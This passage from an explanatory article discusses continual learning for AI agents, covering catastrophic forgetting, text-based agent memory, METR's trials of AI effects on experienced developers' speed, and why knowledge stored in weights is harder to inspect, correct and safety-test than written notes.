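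Repeated small updates for one company or task can also make a model start to lose general abilities it had learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on a panel that Patel hosted in September 2026, Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten said this happens after several hundred updates by self-distillation or by imitation of examples. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, changes the weights less and so preserves more of these abilities, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

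### What deployed agents offer

Deployed agents mostly remember through text, such as Claude Code's saved corrections and session summaries. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments.

Some products do train on how people use them, but they learn from all their users together. Patel reports that Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from them which suggestions people accept. O'Neill describes a slower cycle for Composer, another Cursor model. Every five hours, the company tests an updated version on its internal benchmarks, releases it if it has improved and discards it otherwise.

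As of June 2026, Patel had seen no model learn different things for different users in this way, because one user's sessions provide too little data. The shop's senior engineer, for example, may have left only a few hundred reviews. Engram is one of the start-ups working on the problem. It describes its models as "always training" in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview by one of its investors.

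### METR's trials of experienced developers

If unwritten local knowledge holds AI tools back, the tools should help least where people know the code best. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran in that setting in early 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of the tasks a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

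The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. Beforehand, they had predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five.

One suggested cause of the slowdown is unstated knowledge of the repository. Someone with five years' experience knows which shortcuts the reviewers reject and which odd-looking code has a purpose, information the tool lacks. But the trial varied only whether developers could use AI, so it cannot show how much of the slowdown came from missing knowledge rather than, for instance, the projects' size or their strict quality standards.

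The tools in that trial are now several generations old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
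| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Better tools probably explain part of the change, since many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The effect was also harder to measure in the second trial. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time records unreliable. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, but calls the data very weak evidence of its size.

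The returning developers are the most informative group here because they already knew their projects well at the start. If their improvement is real, AI became useful to them without any training on what they knew. They could supply a missing fact in the prompt or catch a mistake in the result. Such help would not be available to a team that wants an agent to work unsupervised.

The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where one would expect less unstated knowledge. Yet their estimated speed-up was smaller. This result doesn't support the explanation, but the intervals overlap too much to count it as evidence against the explanation.

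METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that developers cannot choose which tasks to submit. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The pilot compared two AI models, so it does not show how either compares with working unaided. Participants given a set task also lack the years of familiarity that made the first trial relevant to local knowledge.

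### What practice adds to text

Practice produces information that nobody had before. If the shop's agent submits clean-ups for review, it finds out which ones the senior engineer rejects. If it changes the order of the monthly report, it may find out that a finance script depended on that order. The agent can write down both discoveries, so it can learn this much from practice without any change to its weights.

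Training could add more when a judgement becomes apparent only across many cases. A summary of 300 reviews contains the patterns its author noticed, but a model trained on the reviews might pick up others that nobody has described. Similarly, a labelled slide of macrophages contains details that a description leaves out. The notepad's poor results are consistent with this, but the agent that beat it read a full record rather than learning through its weights. None of these experiments shows that a leading model learns a workplace's standards better through training than by reading the same cases in full.

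Training is a poor way to store a rare fact, because a model can learn very little from one support ticket about the 40,000 old invoices, and later updates might erase what it learned. A person can add the same fact to an instruction file after a single incident.

Knowledge in the weights is also harder for people to read and correct. Suppose the agent had learned from last year's reviews that the team deletes old status codes. No one could find that rule in a file or trace its origin in the version history. To remove it, the team would have to retrain the model and check that nothing else had changed. A benchmark run every five hours might catch a general decline but would probably miss one wrong rule about invoices.

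The same difficulty affects safety testing. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, unchanging model. If an agent's weights changed every night, Monday's test would not be enough on Tuesday.
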